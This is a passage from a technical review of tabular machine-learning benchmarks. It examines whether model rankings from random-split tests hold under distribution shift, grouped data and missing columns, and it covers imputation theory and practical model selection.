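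Purucker and colleagues describe these rankings as heavily distorted. Both coefficients are still clearly positive, so a model that does better on a random split is more likely than not to do better on new groups. On musk, part of the disagreement may be noise, because almost every model has zero error on the random split and there is very little to rank. The results do show that a random split can make a task look trivial when it is hard for new groups.

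### A column that moves a model from sixth to first

The ranking on grouped data also depends on how a benchmark treats the column that identifies the group. When rows in the same group can have different targets, BeyondArena removes this column so that models don't overfit to it. Conventional models still benefit from the group structure, because BeyondArena tunes them on validation data that are also split by group. Foundation models use all the training rows as context and have no such validation step, so they receive no information about the groups.

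*TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026), the developer's report on the newest TabPFN, includes results with the group column put back. On grouped datasets without the largest tables, this raises TabPFN-3.5's Elo from 1240 to 1288, moving it from sixth place to first. With the large tables included, its Elo rises from 1187 to 1267, moving it from ninth to fourth. These gains probably make TabPFN-3.5 look somewhat too good, because Prior Labs tried several ways of presenting the column and used whichever helped each model most. It tried this on the conventional models only with default settings, not on the tuned and ensembled versions that compete for first place.

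The order among the foundation models is more stable. TabPFN-3.5 is ahead of TabFM, which is ahead of TabPFN-3, both in TabArena's closed environment and on BeyondArena's grouped datasets without large tables. On the grouped datasets, the order is the same with the group column (1288, 1187 and 1176) and without it (1240, 1167 and 1139).

Newer models have narrowed the gap between the families. According to Prior Labs, TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on BeyondArena overall and matches the best conventional models on temporal and grouped data when the largest tables are left out. Tuned MLPs still lead on the full sets of temporal and grouped datasets. Any advantage conventional models have on shifted data can therefore change as new models appear. However, all of these figures come from Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN and employs some of BeyondArena's developers.

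### Do newer foundation models keep their order?

*OrionMoE-v1.0* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings for a larger group of foundation models. Eight of them are rated on both TabArena's classification datasets, which all have random splits, and 98 BeyondArena datasets. We can compare these models' ranks across the two benchmarks, but not their ratings.

| Model | TabArena Elo | Rank | BeyondArena Elo | Rank |
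| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LimiX-2 | 1769 | 1 | 1188 | 4 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1677 | 2 | 1348 | 1 |
| TabFM | 1583 | 3 | 1222 | 3 |
| Causilo | 1530 | 4 | 1268 | 2 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1351 | 5 | 1166 | 5 |
| OrionMoE-Small | 1320 | 6 | 1149 | 6 |
| TabICLv2 | 1277 | 7 | 1089 | 7 |
| TabDPT-1.3 | 1215 | 8 | 1041 | 8 |

The rank correlation is 0.83, which would be unlikely to arise by chance even with only eight models. The bottom four models keep the same ranks, but LimiX-2 drops from first in the closed ranking to fourth on the broader benchmark, where it scores 160 points below TabPFN-3.5.

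This coefficient probably overstates how well a closed ranking holds up under a shift. Most BeyondArena datasets have random splits, and many of them are also in TabArena, so the two rankings share some results. A similar overlap affects the results for Seldon, another recent foundation model. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that it ranks second of 42 entries on BeyondArena's random splits, with an Elo of 1518 compared with 1576 for the leader, Kumo-Tabular, and fourth across all 142 datasets. The drop is small, but 103 of those 142 datasets are the random-split ones behind its second place.

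### Nine foundation models on three shifted datasets

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overlap. It tests each model on familiar and shifted rows from the same dataset, using three tasks from TableShift. The nine models are four versions of TabPFN (v2, v2.5, v2.6 and v3), TabICL, TabICLv2, Mitra, LimiX and TabFM. The paper gives them the training rows as context, without any tuning, and scores them by ROC-AUC.

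| Dataset | What differs in the shifted rows | Closed test rows | Shifted test rows | Order of the models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Childhood Lead | Household poverty level | 1,476 | 11,466 | TabPFN v2 and v3 are highest in both settings |
| Voting | Southern states instead of other regions | 4,694 | 23,103 | Most models are close together in both settings |
| HELOC (home-equity loans) | Estimated credit risk, and with it the share who repay | 278 | 6,914 | TabICL and TabICLv2 are highest under shift, but not in the closed environment |

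On Childhood Lead, where models predict raised lead levels in children's blood, the top models stay ahead. TabICL and TabICLv2 start with lower scores and lose more. On Voting, where models predict who votes in presidential elections, every model except Mitra has a closed ROC-AUC between 0.88 and 0.90, and the losses are small. These scores are so close that their order matters little in practice.

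HELOC is the only one of the three where a different group of models leads after the shift. But its closed test has only 278 rows, and the models' closed scores all lie between 0.70 and 0.74. At that size, a ROC-AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.03 even if the two classes are equally common. Differences between models tested on the same rows are usually estimated more precisely than that, but the closed ranking could still be largely due to chance. HELOC is therefore weak evidence that the shift changed which models lead.

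Loza and colleagues conclude that the relationship between closed scores and scores under shift, known from older tabular models, also holds for foundation models. They don't give a coefficient, and their claim that the TabPFN versions have the best scores in both settings on all three datasets contradicts their own account of HELOC. Their conclusion is plausible for Childhood Lead, but the study is too small to show how often it holds.

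The HELOC results also depend heavily on the measure. In TableShift, accuracy falls by 22.6 points on HELOC, the second-largest loss of the 15 tasks, and by 5.1 points on Childhood Lead. The foundation models' ROC-AUC falls more on Childhood Lead than on HELOC, and by no more than 0.060 on any dataset. The two comparisons use different models, but the reversal is what one would expect if much of HELOC's loss of accuracy comes from the changed share of borrowers who repay.

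Loza and colleagues also compare models by pretraining data. The group they class as pretrained on real tables has the highest average score under shift but also the largest average gap (0.019, compared with 0.012 for the group pretrained on synthetic tables). They attribute its lead to higher closed scores rather than greater stability. CatBoost similarly stayed ahead in TabFSBench's regression tasks despite losing more. The grouping is doubtful, however, because TabFM is in the real-data group although Loza and colleagues describe it as trained on synthetic tables, and the mixed group contains only Mitra.

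Memory limits also affect the comparison. TabFM and LimiX have no Voting results, and Mitra can take at most 10,000 training rows, fewer than Childhood Lead and Voting provide. Mitra's low scores on those two datasets may be partly due to having less context.

### When a better closed score goes with a worse shifted score

The studies so far mostly find a positive or weak relationship. However, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that on several real datasets, beyond a certain point, models with higher closed scores do worse under shift.

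Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of how they selected models. Researchers commonly train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best closed score. If a version with a slightly lower closed score does better under shift, they discard it before plotting the results. The remaining models may then lie on a rising line even though some discarded versions did better on the shifted data.

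Miller and colleagues partly answer this objection. They plotted networks after every pass through the training data and varied model size, training settings and the number of training images, so their plots include many models that nobody would have selected. On CIFAR-10.2, all of these models lay on the same line, and the pattern was the same for four other shifts. Selection therefore can't explain the line on those datasets. It could still explain a line on others, especially those like Camelyon17, where models with the same closed score differ widely on the shifted data.

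In BeyondArena, Purucker and colleagues tuned three kinds of model on temporal and grouped datasets twice, once with validation rows chosen at random and once with validation rows split by time or group. Splitting by time or group gave better results under shift for LightGBM and linear models, but made little difference for ExtraTrees, a relative of the random forest. So the settings with the best closed score were not always the best for shifted data. The overall order of the models barely changed, though, which suggests that selecting by closed score matters more when choosing a model's settings than when choosing between models.

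In *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that the relationship can turn negative when the training data have some wrong labels and many nuisance features, which are columns unrelated to the target. A flexible model can use the nuisance features to memorise the wrong labels. This may do little harm while those features behave as they did in training, but when they shift, the memorised exceptions can affect many other rows. Sanyal and colleagues show this in synthetic and real data, and find that more training data need not help.

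Real tables often have both mislabelled rows and irrelevant columns, so this could happen in practice. It is unclear how often it does, but the positive correlation across TableShift's tasks suggests that it isn't usual.

### Missing columns as a distribution shift

Mean imputation turns feature decrement into a distribution shift, but missing columns differ from most of the shifts above, so the closed ranking may not carry over as well.

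Feature shift changes the inputs more drastically. Voters in the South differ from voters elsewhere on average, but many of them resemble someone in the training data, while a row with training means in half of its columns may not resemble anyone. The closest parallel in the image tests is artificial damage to the pictures. There, the line explains 99.0% of the variation under simulated fog and 94.0% under changed brightness, but it does not hold under Gaussian noise.

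Removing columns can also cause much larger losses. Removing two columns from the electricity dataset lowers ModernNCA's accuracy by over five times as many points as the boosted trees' median loss in TableShift. On the heart dataset, ModernNCA's losses are small and the closed ranking holds. This fits the idea that rankings hold better under mild shifts than severe ones, but two datasets are not enough to establish it.

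TabFSBench removes columns from the same test rows, so class shares, which explain much of the variation in TableShift, stay fixed. On the electricity dataset, ModernNCA has higher closed accuracy than CatBoost but falls behind it once two columns are missing, so something other than closed accuracy and class shares must also affect the ranking.

Finally, mean imputation changes how the entries in a column relate to the target. The model treats a filled-in average as a measurement, so it predicts the risk for patients whose value really is average. The actual risk is that of all patients with the same values in the remaining columns.

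Suppose a disease depends on a single measurement. A third of the patients have a low value, a third have an average value and a third have a high value. The disease affects 80% of patients with a low or high value and 20% of those with an average value. The measurement has no linear correlation with the disease. A flexible model learns the pattern and predicts disease only for low and high values. A linear model cannot use the pattern, so it predicts disease for everyone.

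| | Flexible model | Linear model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy with the measurement | 80% | 60% |
| Prediction after mean imputation | Everyone is healthy | Everyone is sick |
| Accuracy after mean imputation | 40% | 60% |

The flexible model loses half its accuracy and falls 20 points behind the linear model because it associates every filled-in value with low risk.

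## What would a theory have to show?

In *TabFSBench*, Cheng and colleagues call for a theory linking closed and shifted scores. Such a theory would deal with risk, a model's expected loss on a new row. Risk is the expected squared error in regression and the probability of a wrong answer in classification. A model's added loss is its risk with columns missing minus its closed risk. Unlike the gap, it is not a percentage.

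Suppose model A's closed risk is lower than model B's by a margin *m*. A stays ahead under the shift exactly when

added loss of A − added loss of B < *m*

On the electricity dataset, ModernNCA has an error rate of 0.059 in the closed environment and CatBoost has 0.120, a margin of 0.061. Removing two columns at random adds 0.277 to ModernNCA's error rate and 0.164 to CatBoost's. The difference between these increases, 0.113, exceeds the margin, so CatBoost then has the lower error rate.

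A theory therefore has to bound how much more one model loses than another. A low closed risk alone is not enough to establish that bound. If a model uses a continuous measurement, changing its predictions only for rows where that measurement exactly equals the training mean leaves the closed risk the same, because such rows have probability zero in the closed environment. But when the measurement is missing and mean imputation fills it in, every row is of this kind, so the shifted risk can be anything. Nobody builds models like that, but the example shows that any guarantee needs a further assumption about the models, the data or the filling rule.

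### Two correlated columns

Linear models are simple enough to work out in full. Shift every column so that its mean is zero, and let the target be a weighted sum of the columns plus noise with variance *s*². The true weights are *b*\*, and a model uses weights *b*. The matrix Σ holds the variance of each column and the covariance of each pair. Then

closed risk = *s*² + (*b* − *b*\*)′Σ(*b* − *b*\*)

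The last term is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the best possible one, or the excess risk. Mean imputation puts a zero in each missing column. Since any weight times zero is zero, this has the same effect as setting the weights of those columns to zero. If *b*₀ stands for the weights after that change, then

shifted risk = *s*² + (*b*₀ − *b*\*)′Σ(*b*₀ − *b*\*)

Suppose two columns, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The target is *x*₁ plus noise of variance 0.1. Model A has the correct weights, (1, 0), and model B has weights (0.5, 0.5).

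| | Model A | Model B | Retrained on what remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both columns | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Without *x*₁ | 1.10 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Without *x*₂ | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Average with one column missing | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.195 |

No model can have a lower closed risk than A, and B's is 0.05 higher. But when *x*₁ is missing, A predicts the mean for every row, even though *x*₂ is still available and contains most of the same information. On average, the shift adds 0.50 to A's loss and 0.25 to B's, so B has the lower average loss after the shift.

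How common this is depends on the correlation between the columns. If it is *r*, the closed margin between A and B is 0.5 × (1 − *r*), and B is ahead on average with one column missing whenever *r* is above 0.5. At *r* = 0.99, the closed risks are 0.100 for A and 0.105 for B, a difference that might not be detectable with a test set of ordinary size. Without *x*₁, the risks are 1.10 for A and 0.36 for B. Overlapping columns make it possible to predict well after a loss, but they also allow models with very different weights to have almost the same closed score.

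### When the columns do not overlap

If the columns are uncorrelated, linear models behave quite differently. Let *V* be the variance of the true weighted sum, *E* a model's closed excess risk, and *p* the share of columns removed. Averaged over all sets of columns of that size, as in the random scenario,

shifted risk = *s*² + *pV* + (1 − *p*)*E*

Each column is missing from a share *p* of the sets. In those sets, every model loses the column's whole contribution, regardless of the weight it gave the column, and in the rest it makes its usual error on the column. The terms *s*² and *pV* are the same for all models, so at every shift level below 100% the models rank exactly as they did in the closed environment.

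The added loss is *p*(*V* − *E*), which is largest for the models with the lowest closed risk. In TabFSBench's regression tasks, the models that did best in the closed environment also lost the most, and the order hardly changed up to a 60% shift. The formula doesn't explain these results, because the columns of those tables are correlated and most of the models are not linear, but it shows that both patterns can arise together without an unusual cause.

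The guarantee holds only on average. A model that led because it weighted one column better can fall behind if that column disappears.

If an uncorrelated column has a true weight of zero, any weight a model gives it only adds error. Mean imputation removes that error, which fits the small gains from removing weak columns in TabFSBench. Sanyal and colleagues prove that a linear classifier can do very badly when such nuisance columns shift, but their mechanism does not apply when a nuisance column disappears, because imputing the mean removes the error that column added.

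### Any model under squared error

Something similar holds for trees and networks. Let *v* be the root mean square change in a model's predictions when the tester fills in the missing columns, and let *e* be the square root of its closed excess risk. Expanding the square gives

*v*² − 2*ve* ≤ added loss ≤ *v*² + 2*ve*

For the best possible closed model *e* is zero, so the added loss is exactly *v*². A good closed score keeps *e* small but puts no limit on *v*. (Under accuracy, the share of rows whose predicted class flips plays a similar role: a model's error rate cannot rise by more than that share.)

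Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, construct a case in which *v* is large enough to ruin the best model. The training data are complete, but one column is always missing at test time, which is feature decrement with a filling value of zero. With one choice of numbers, a sensor *x*₂ measures the quantity of interest plus a disturbance with three times the standard deviation. Another column, *x*₁, records the disturbance, so the best model subtracts it. The target also has noise of variance 1.

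| | Closed risk | Risk without *x*₁ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best closed model | 1 | 10 |
| Always predicting the mean | 2 | 2 |
| Retrained on *x*₂ alone | | 1.9 |

Without *x*₁, the model still relies on a sensor reading that it can no longer correct. Zhou and colleagues prove that the ratio of its risk to that of predicting the mean can be arbitrarily large. So a theorem restricted to the best closed model would still be false without further conditions, even for linear models with normally distributed columns.

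### The Gaussian explanation of the straight line

The image classifiers whose accuracies lay on a straight line suggest that such conditions exist for some shifts. Older theory does not explain the line. As Miller and colleagues note, it bounds the change in accuracy by a distance between the two distributions, such as the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. Under mean imputation this distance is 1, because a continuous column equals its mean with probability 0 before the shift and 1 after it, so the bound allows any accuracy.

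Miller and colleagues propose a simple model instead. It has two equally common classes with means μ and −μ. Within each class, the columns vary independently around the mean with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier predicts the class from the sign of a weighted sum of the columns. The shift multiplies the class means by α, multiplies σ by γ, and moves the means by a distance β in a random direction.

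On the stretched scale, where 50% accuracy becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1, they prove that the shifted accuracy is α/γ times the closed accuracy. With *d* columns and a probability of at least 1 − δ, the deviation from this line is at most

(β / γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / *d*)

With enough columns, all linear classifiers lie close to one rising line, so only classifiers that are nearly tied can swap ranks. None of the assumptions fits well when a single column is lost.

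| Assumption | When one column becomes constant |
| --- | --- |
| The class means shrink by the same factor in all columns | The difference between the classes vanishes in one column and stays the same in the others |
| The spread changes by the same factor in all columns | The spread drops to zero in one column and stays the same in the others |
| The direction of any other movement is unrelated to the classifier's weights | The change is along the lost column, and training gave that column a large weight if it was useful |
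| There are many columns | TabFSBench's twelve datasets have between 4 and 54 |

The number of columns alone makes a large difference to the limit on the deviation. Suppose that β/γσ is 1 and δ is 0.05. On the stretched scale, the deviation is then at most 0.05 for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image and at most 0.82 for the eleven columns of the heart dataset. If α and γ are equal, a classifier with 84% closed accuracy on the heart dataset could have an accuracy anywhere from 57% to 97% after the shift.

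Miller and colleagues used images to test the assumption about spread. When they added noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, a line explained 93% of the variation between models. When the noise was independent across pixels, a line explained 44%. A constant column changes the covariance more unevenly than either kind of noise.

Part of the result still holds if the columns are independent, the classes are equally common, and the signal is spread over many weak columns, of which a random share *p* disappears. Every linear classifier that spreads its weights in the same way then keeps about 1 − *p* of both its signal and its noise variance. Its accuracy on the stretched scale is multiplied by √(1 − *p*), which again gives a line. With half the columns gone, an accuracy of 84% falls to 76%, and one of 97.7% falls to 92%. A table like electricity is far from this case, because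 some models rely mostly on one or two of its eight columns.

### Models that fail on the same rows

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, assume that a weaker model is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong, but make no assumption about the shape of the data. They compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large photo collection. In every pair, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on less than 9% of the images, and in about three quarters of the pairs, on less than 5%.

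The second assumption is that the shift changes the pattern of the models' errors only slightly. Any three models can be right or wrong on a row in eight combinations. The probability of each combination, except all right and all wrong, may change only within set limits. Between ImageNet and a later collection made in the same way, none of these six probabilities rose by more than 38% plus 0.008 or fell by more than 31% plus 0.005. If both assumptions hold, the models' accuracies before and after the shift lie close to a line.

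Neither assumption is enough alone. In one of the paper's examples, three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% make mistakes independently, and the shift stays within the ImageNet limits. After the shift, their accuracies are 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the weakest model overtakes the middle one. In another example, the stronger models are right wherever the weaker ones are, both before and after the shift, but the shift is large and the accuracies do not lie close to any line.

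Mania and Sra prove that models' accuracies fall close to a line. They don't discuss whether models keep their order, but their definitions also give a condition for that. Let *D* be the share of closed rows on which only the weaker of two models is right. Only the stronger model is right on a share *m* + *D*. Under the ImageNet limits, after the shift, the share on which only the stronger model is right is at least 0.69(*m* + *D*) − 0.010, and the share on which only the weaker one is right is at most 1.38*D* + 0.016. (Each share covers two of the combinations above, which doubles the small constants.) The stronger model therefore stays ahead if *m* is larger than *D* + 0.038.

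This condition can be tested on the electricity dataset, where ModernNCA's closed accuracy is 0.941 and NODE's is 0.633, a margin of 0.308. ModernNCA is wrong on 5.9% of the rows, so *D* is at most 0.059 and the required margin is at most 0.097. ModernNCA should therefore stay ahead easily. But with three of the eight columns removed, its accuracy is 0.564 and NODE's is 0.599, so the limits that held for the photographs do not hold here.

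The assumption about similar mistakes is harder to judge, because we can't tell from published accuracies which rows each model gets right. Mania and Sra say they do not know why image classifiers resemble each other so much. Boosted trees, nearest-neighbour networks and MLPs use columns differently, so a missing column could make their mistakes less alike even if they were similar before.

Two other explanations are no easier to apply to feature shift. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) treats a new test set as the same easy and hard images in different proportions. Models' accuracies on the two test sets then fall on a line if each model's accuracy on the hard images follows from its accuracy on the easy ones. This explanation doesn't cover rows with filled-in columns, which are a new kind of row. *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized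 Risk Minimization* (2022) comes closer to what is needed by proving that shifted risk rises with closed risk across training methods. But the proof applies only to one specific model of shift, in the limit of very large problems. In smaller problems, a model with lower closed risk can have higher shifted risk.

### A different best predictor for each set of columns

Research on missing data starts from a different place. Josse, Prost and colleagues (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, write the best predictor as a collection of separate predictors, one for each set of available columns. With *d* columns there can be 2*ᵈ* of them. In the two-column example there are four:

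- with both columns, predict *x*₁;
- without *x*₁, predict 0.9 × *x*₂;
- without *x*₂, predict *x*₁;
- with neither, predict 0.

No single pair of weights gives all four under mean imputation, because *x*₂ needs a weight of 0 when *x*₁ is present and 0.9 when it is absent. The closed score measures only the predictor for complete rows. Josse and colleagues remark that missing values that appear only in the test data require dedicated methods.

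One of their theorems does apply to complete training data. It assumes that the model is the best possible on complete rows, and that whether a value is missing depends only on columns that are always present. Under these assumptions, multiple imputation gives the best possible prediction whichever columns are missing. In this method, the user draws many plausible values for the missing columns, given the ones that remain, and averages the model's predictions over them.

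The result extends to imperfect models. Averaging a model's errors over the plausible values of the missing columns cannot increase their mean square. Under squared error, the model's excess risk relative to the best predictor for the remaining columns is therefore at most its closed excess risk. So the closed leader can fall behind another model by at most its own closed excess risk, whereas mean imputation gives no such guarantee.

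For linear models, filling in the best single estimate has the same effect as averaging. In the example, this means replacing a missing *x*₁ with 0.9 × *x*₂, and a missing *x*₂ with 0.9 × *x*₁.

| Filling rule | Model A, one column missing | Model B, one column missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Estimate from the other column | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

The better filling rule restores the closed order and brings both models to within 0.003 of the best possible risk.

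Filling in a missing value with a single estimate is less reliable when the model is curved. In an example from Josse and colleagues, a column is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target is its square. When the column is missing, the best prediction is 1/3, the average of the squares, but filling in the mean gives 1/4, the square of the average. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) bounds the resulting excess risk by the product of how sharply the function bends and how uncertain the missing value is given the others. In the example with the square, the bound is 1/144, which equals the squared difference between 1/3 and 1/4. In the paper's simulations with 50 columns and half the values missing, this method came close to the best possible prediction unless the function bent sharply and the columns were only weakly correlated.

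All of this assumes the user knows how the missing values depend on the remaining ones, which they can estimate only roughly from 918 patients. The condition on why values are missing may also fail, for instance if frail patients miss the stress test and the table doesn't record frailty.

### Why results that favour simple imputation do not apply

The best-known results in this literature seem to support mean imputation. Josse and colleagues prove that filling a missing column with a constant gives the best possible predictor in the long run, if the learner is flexible enough. Le Morvan and colleagues extend this to almost any smooth filling rule and any reason for missing values, and *Imputation for prediction* (2024) also concludes that good prediction does not in theory require good imputation.

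These theorems require the training data to contain missing values. Le Morvan and colleagues picture complete rows with three columns as points in a room. Rows whose missing value in one column has been filled in lie on a surface, and each set of missing columns has its own surface. Because the surfaces hardly overlap, a flexible learner can recognise from a row's position which columns are missing and learn a separate predictor for each surface. A model trained on complete rows has had no examples from which to learn to treat those surfaces differently.

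A tree can recognize filled-in rows by splitting just below and just above the constant, which isolates them. *missForestPredict* (2024) suggests, without proving it, that this is why tree models predicted well with mean imputation in its tests. Training on complete rows doesn't favor that pair of splits, because there are no filled-in rows to isolate.

The two-column example shows how unfamiliar the filled-in rows can be. Among complete rows with *x*₁ close to zero, 95% have an *x*₂ between −0.85 and 0.85. After mean imputation of *x*₁, 39% of all rows fall outside that range.

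Zhou and colleagues prove that if a model's inputs include a marker for missing values, and the reason for missingness meets a condition like the one above, the relation between inputs and target is the same before and after the shift. The remaining problem is covariate shift, which is usually easier to handle. But the marker is not enough on its own because, as they also point out, the two datasets may not overlap. If every training row is complete, the marker always has the same value in training, and the model cannot learn what the other value means.

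Hiding values during training creates the overlap. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (2023) relies on the fact that the best predictor for each set of columns can stay the same when the frequencies of the sets change, so a model that learns all these predictors can cope with new frequencies. *MIRRAMS* (2025) hides additional training values to stand in for the unknown pattern of missing values at test time, but hiding the wrong share of values can harm performance.

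Without a marker, such training worsens closed performance. Zhou and colleagues show that in linear regression, setting values to zero at random acts like a penalty on large weights, which spreads weight over correlated columns. If each column in the two-column example is set to zero in a random fifth of the training rows, the best weights are about 0.73 and 0.37. The closed risk rises from 0.10 to 0.13, so a closed ranking would place this model behind A, but the average risk with one column missing falls from 0.60 to 0.37.

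### Conditions that would preserve the order

Each condition in the table is sufficient for the result beside it, so the order can also persist where none of them holds.

| Condition | What follows | Experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear models, uncorrelated columns, random removal | The average order is the same at every level below 100% | Generate tables that differ only in how correlated the columns are, and check whether the rank correlation falls as they become more correlated |
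| Squared error, and *v*² + 2*ve* for model A is less than *m* plus *v*² − 2*ve* for model B | A stays ahead of B | In generated data, where *e* is known, measure how far each model's predictions move and predict which pairs change places |
| Many weak columns, independent within each class, lost at random; linear classifiers with similarly spread weights | Accuracies lie near a rising line | Spread the same total signal over 10, 100 and 1,000 columns and compare the fit |
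| Weaker models are seldom right where stronger ones fail, and the shift changes these patterns little | Pairs with a large enough margin keep their order | Record each model's right and wrong answers row by row, with and without the columns |
| Squared error, and correct multiple imputation from the remaining columns | The closed leader trails by at most its closed excess risk | Repeat the random scenario with mean imputation and multiple imputation on the same sets of columns |
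| Validation rows lack the same columns, equally often and for the same reasons, as the test rows | The ranking on those validation rows carries over, apart from sampling error | Rank models on validation rows with 20% of the columns missing, then test at 20% and at 60% |

In the last case, the ranking that carries over is based on incomplete rows, so the ordinary closed-environment score still cannot replace a test with missing columns.

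Comparing filling rules would be the most informative experiment to run on the existing benchmark, because only the filled-in values would change while the models and lost columns stayed the same. If the rank correlation on electricity rose clearly, much of the reordering would come from mean imputation. If it did not change, the result would be harder to interpret, because the imputation might have been poor or the models' errors in the closed environment might be large enough for the order to change anyway.

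Generated data can separate these explanations, because the experimenter knows the true distribution and can draw the missing values from it. A useful design would vary the correlation between columns, the number of useful columns and the rule for filling in missing values independently, and train the same boosted trees, nearest-neighbour networks and MLPs on every table. Researchers would still need to check which of the generated tables real ones resemble.

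## How should a model be chosen when columns may disappear?

The conditions that preserve a ranking are hard to check on a real table, so a developer who expects missing columns has to compare the candidates' shifted scores as well as their closed ones. How much weight each score deserves depends on how often columns go missing. If one particular set of columns is missing with probability *q* and all columns arrive otherwise, then

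expected score = (1 − *q*) × closed score + *q* × shifted score

With several possible sets of missing columns, each shifted score is weighted by the probability of its own set.

If model A leads model B by *a* with all columns and trails it by *b* under the shift, A has the higher expected score as long as *q*, the probability of the shift, is below *a* / (*a* + *b*). In the two-class averages that Cheng and colleagues published with their study of TabPFN v2, ModernNCA leads the MLP by 0.064 in the closed environment and trails it by 0.073 at a 20% shift. ModernNCA therefore has the higher expected score if the probability of that shift is below 0.064 / 0.137, or about 0.47.

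| Model | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.4 | *q* = 0.6 | *q* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModernNCA | 0.869 | 0.837 | 0.805 | 0.772 | 0.708 |
| MLP | 0.805 | 0.800 | 0.795 | 0.791 | 0.781 |
| CatBoost | 0.869 | 0.862 | 0.855 | 0.848 | 0.834 |

(If the published gaps are really percentages, as seems likely, the break-even point moves to 0.53.)

The developer can avoid this trade-off by choosing CatBoost, which ties with ModernNCA when all columns are present and beats both models at every other value of *q*. This choice doesn't require an estimate of *q*.

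The same trade-off appears again on tasks with three or four classes, where ModernNCA leads CatBoost by 0.906 to 0.837 in the closed environment but trails it by 0.700 to 0.714 at a 40% shift. ModernNCA is the better choice unless the columns are missing more than 83% of the time. Losing first place under a shift is therefore not enough reason to reject a model.

A system that can detect which columns are missing could also use ModernNCA for complete rows and CatBoost for the rest. At *q* = 0.5, this raises expected accuracy from 0.803 to 0.810, which may not justify maintaining two models.

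The same calculation works for a single column. On the electricity dataset, ModernNCA's ROC-AUC is 0.985 with all columns and CatBoost's is 0.953. If a sensor fails for whole days at a time and ROC-AUC is computed separately for each day, ModernNCA has the higher average until the most correlated column is missing on about 30% of days. If the second most correlated column fails instead, ModernNCA stays ahead however often that happens. Without the most correlated column, no model with believable results scores above 0.700, so a spare sensor would help more than a different model.

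Accuracies can be averaged directly in this way, but RMSE requires averaging the squared errors before taking the root. Each shifted score should also be measured on the kind of row that will lack those columns, since such rows may be harder to predict than the rest.

### A test on held-out data

A developer can estimate these scores with the held-out rows that produced the closed ranking:

1. List the groups of columns that fail together, and estimate how often each group fails.
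2. Remove one group from the held-out rows, then the next, and then any combination that is likely to occur.
3. Fill the holes exactly as the deployed system would.
4. Score every trained model on each version, rank the models for each group, and weight the scores by the estimated probabilities.

The groups usually follow from how the data are collected. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) deals with seismic stations that are sometimes out of service, and treats each station's measurements as one block that is either entirely present or entirely missing. In the heart dataset, the four stress-test columns would form such a block.

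The third step matters because deployed systems often don't use mean imputation. According to *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026), most industrial sensor systems carry the last valid reading forward. That reading may be close to the true value after half an hour but far from it after a week, so the test should include outages of realistic length and keep the rows in time order.

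The system also has to detect a faulty sensor before it can replace the readings. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark of sensor failures, describes the training mean as the simplest replacement after detection. If faults can go undetected, the test should give the models the faulty sensor's readings instead of replacement values.

The test takes little compute because it requires no training. If the heart dataset's columns fell into four groups that can fail, plus a few columns that are always available, the table would have 15 incomplete versions. Testing 24 models on all of them would take 360 rounds of prediction on a few hundred rows. By comparison, BeyondArena tries 25 random configurations of each conventional model, each of which must be trained separately. The saving is smaller for a tabular foundation model, which does most of its computation at prediction time. Testing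 it on 15 more versions of the table can take about 15 times as much compute as the closed test.

Small test sets are a bigger problem than computing time. With 275 test patients, an accuracy of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a one-point lead for a single group is weak evidence. Cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn, would test on all 918 patients and reduce the standard error to about 0.01.

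Past rows with real gaps are valuable because they reflect why values go missing in practice, but there may be very few. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026), a study of health records, found 16 combinations of missing biomarkers, with between 1 and 243 patients each. One patient is too few to rank models, so for rare combinations the developer has to remove columns from complete rows and accept that the patients in those rows may differ from those who will really lack the values.

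### A separate model for each set of columns

Instead of filling in a missing column, the developer can train another model without it. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost (2007), in *Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models*, compared this with two other treatments on 15 datasets. They trained classification trees on complete rows, then removed the columns used in each tree's top two levels from the test rows, so the feature decrement affected the columns the tree needed most.

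| Treatment | Average relative loss of accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Separate model without the missing columns | 3.76% |
| Estimating the missing value from the remaining columns | 8.73% |
| Following every branch and averaging the predictions (the method of the C4.5 tree program) | 12.98% |

The separate models did better than estimation on 14 of the 15 datasets. They also did best on four business datasets with real missing values, but by at most 3.4 points.

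In an example from the paper, columns A and B are identical, and both equal the target. A tree trained on both needs only A, so it may never use B. When A is missing, C4.5's method, which averages over the tree's branches, has no other column to use, while a separate model trained without A learns to use B. Estimating A also works in this case, because B gives its exact value. But when the remaining columns predict the missing one poorly, the estimate is unreliable, and averaging over the branches tends to work better. The developer can check this in advance by measuring how well the other columns predict each column in the training data.

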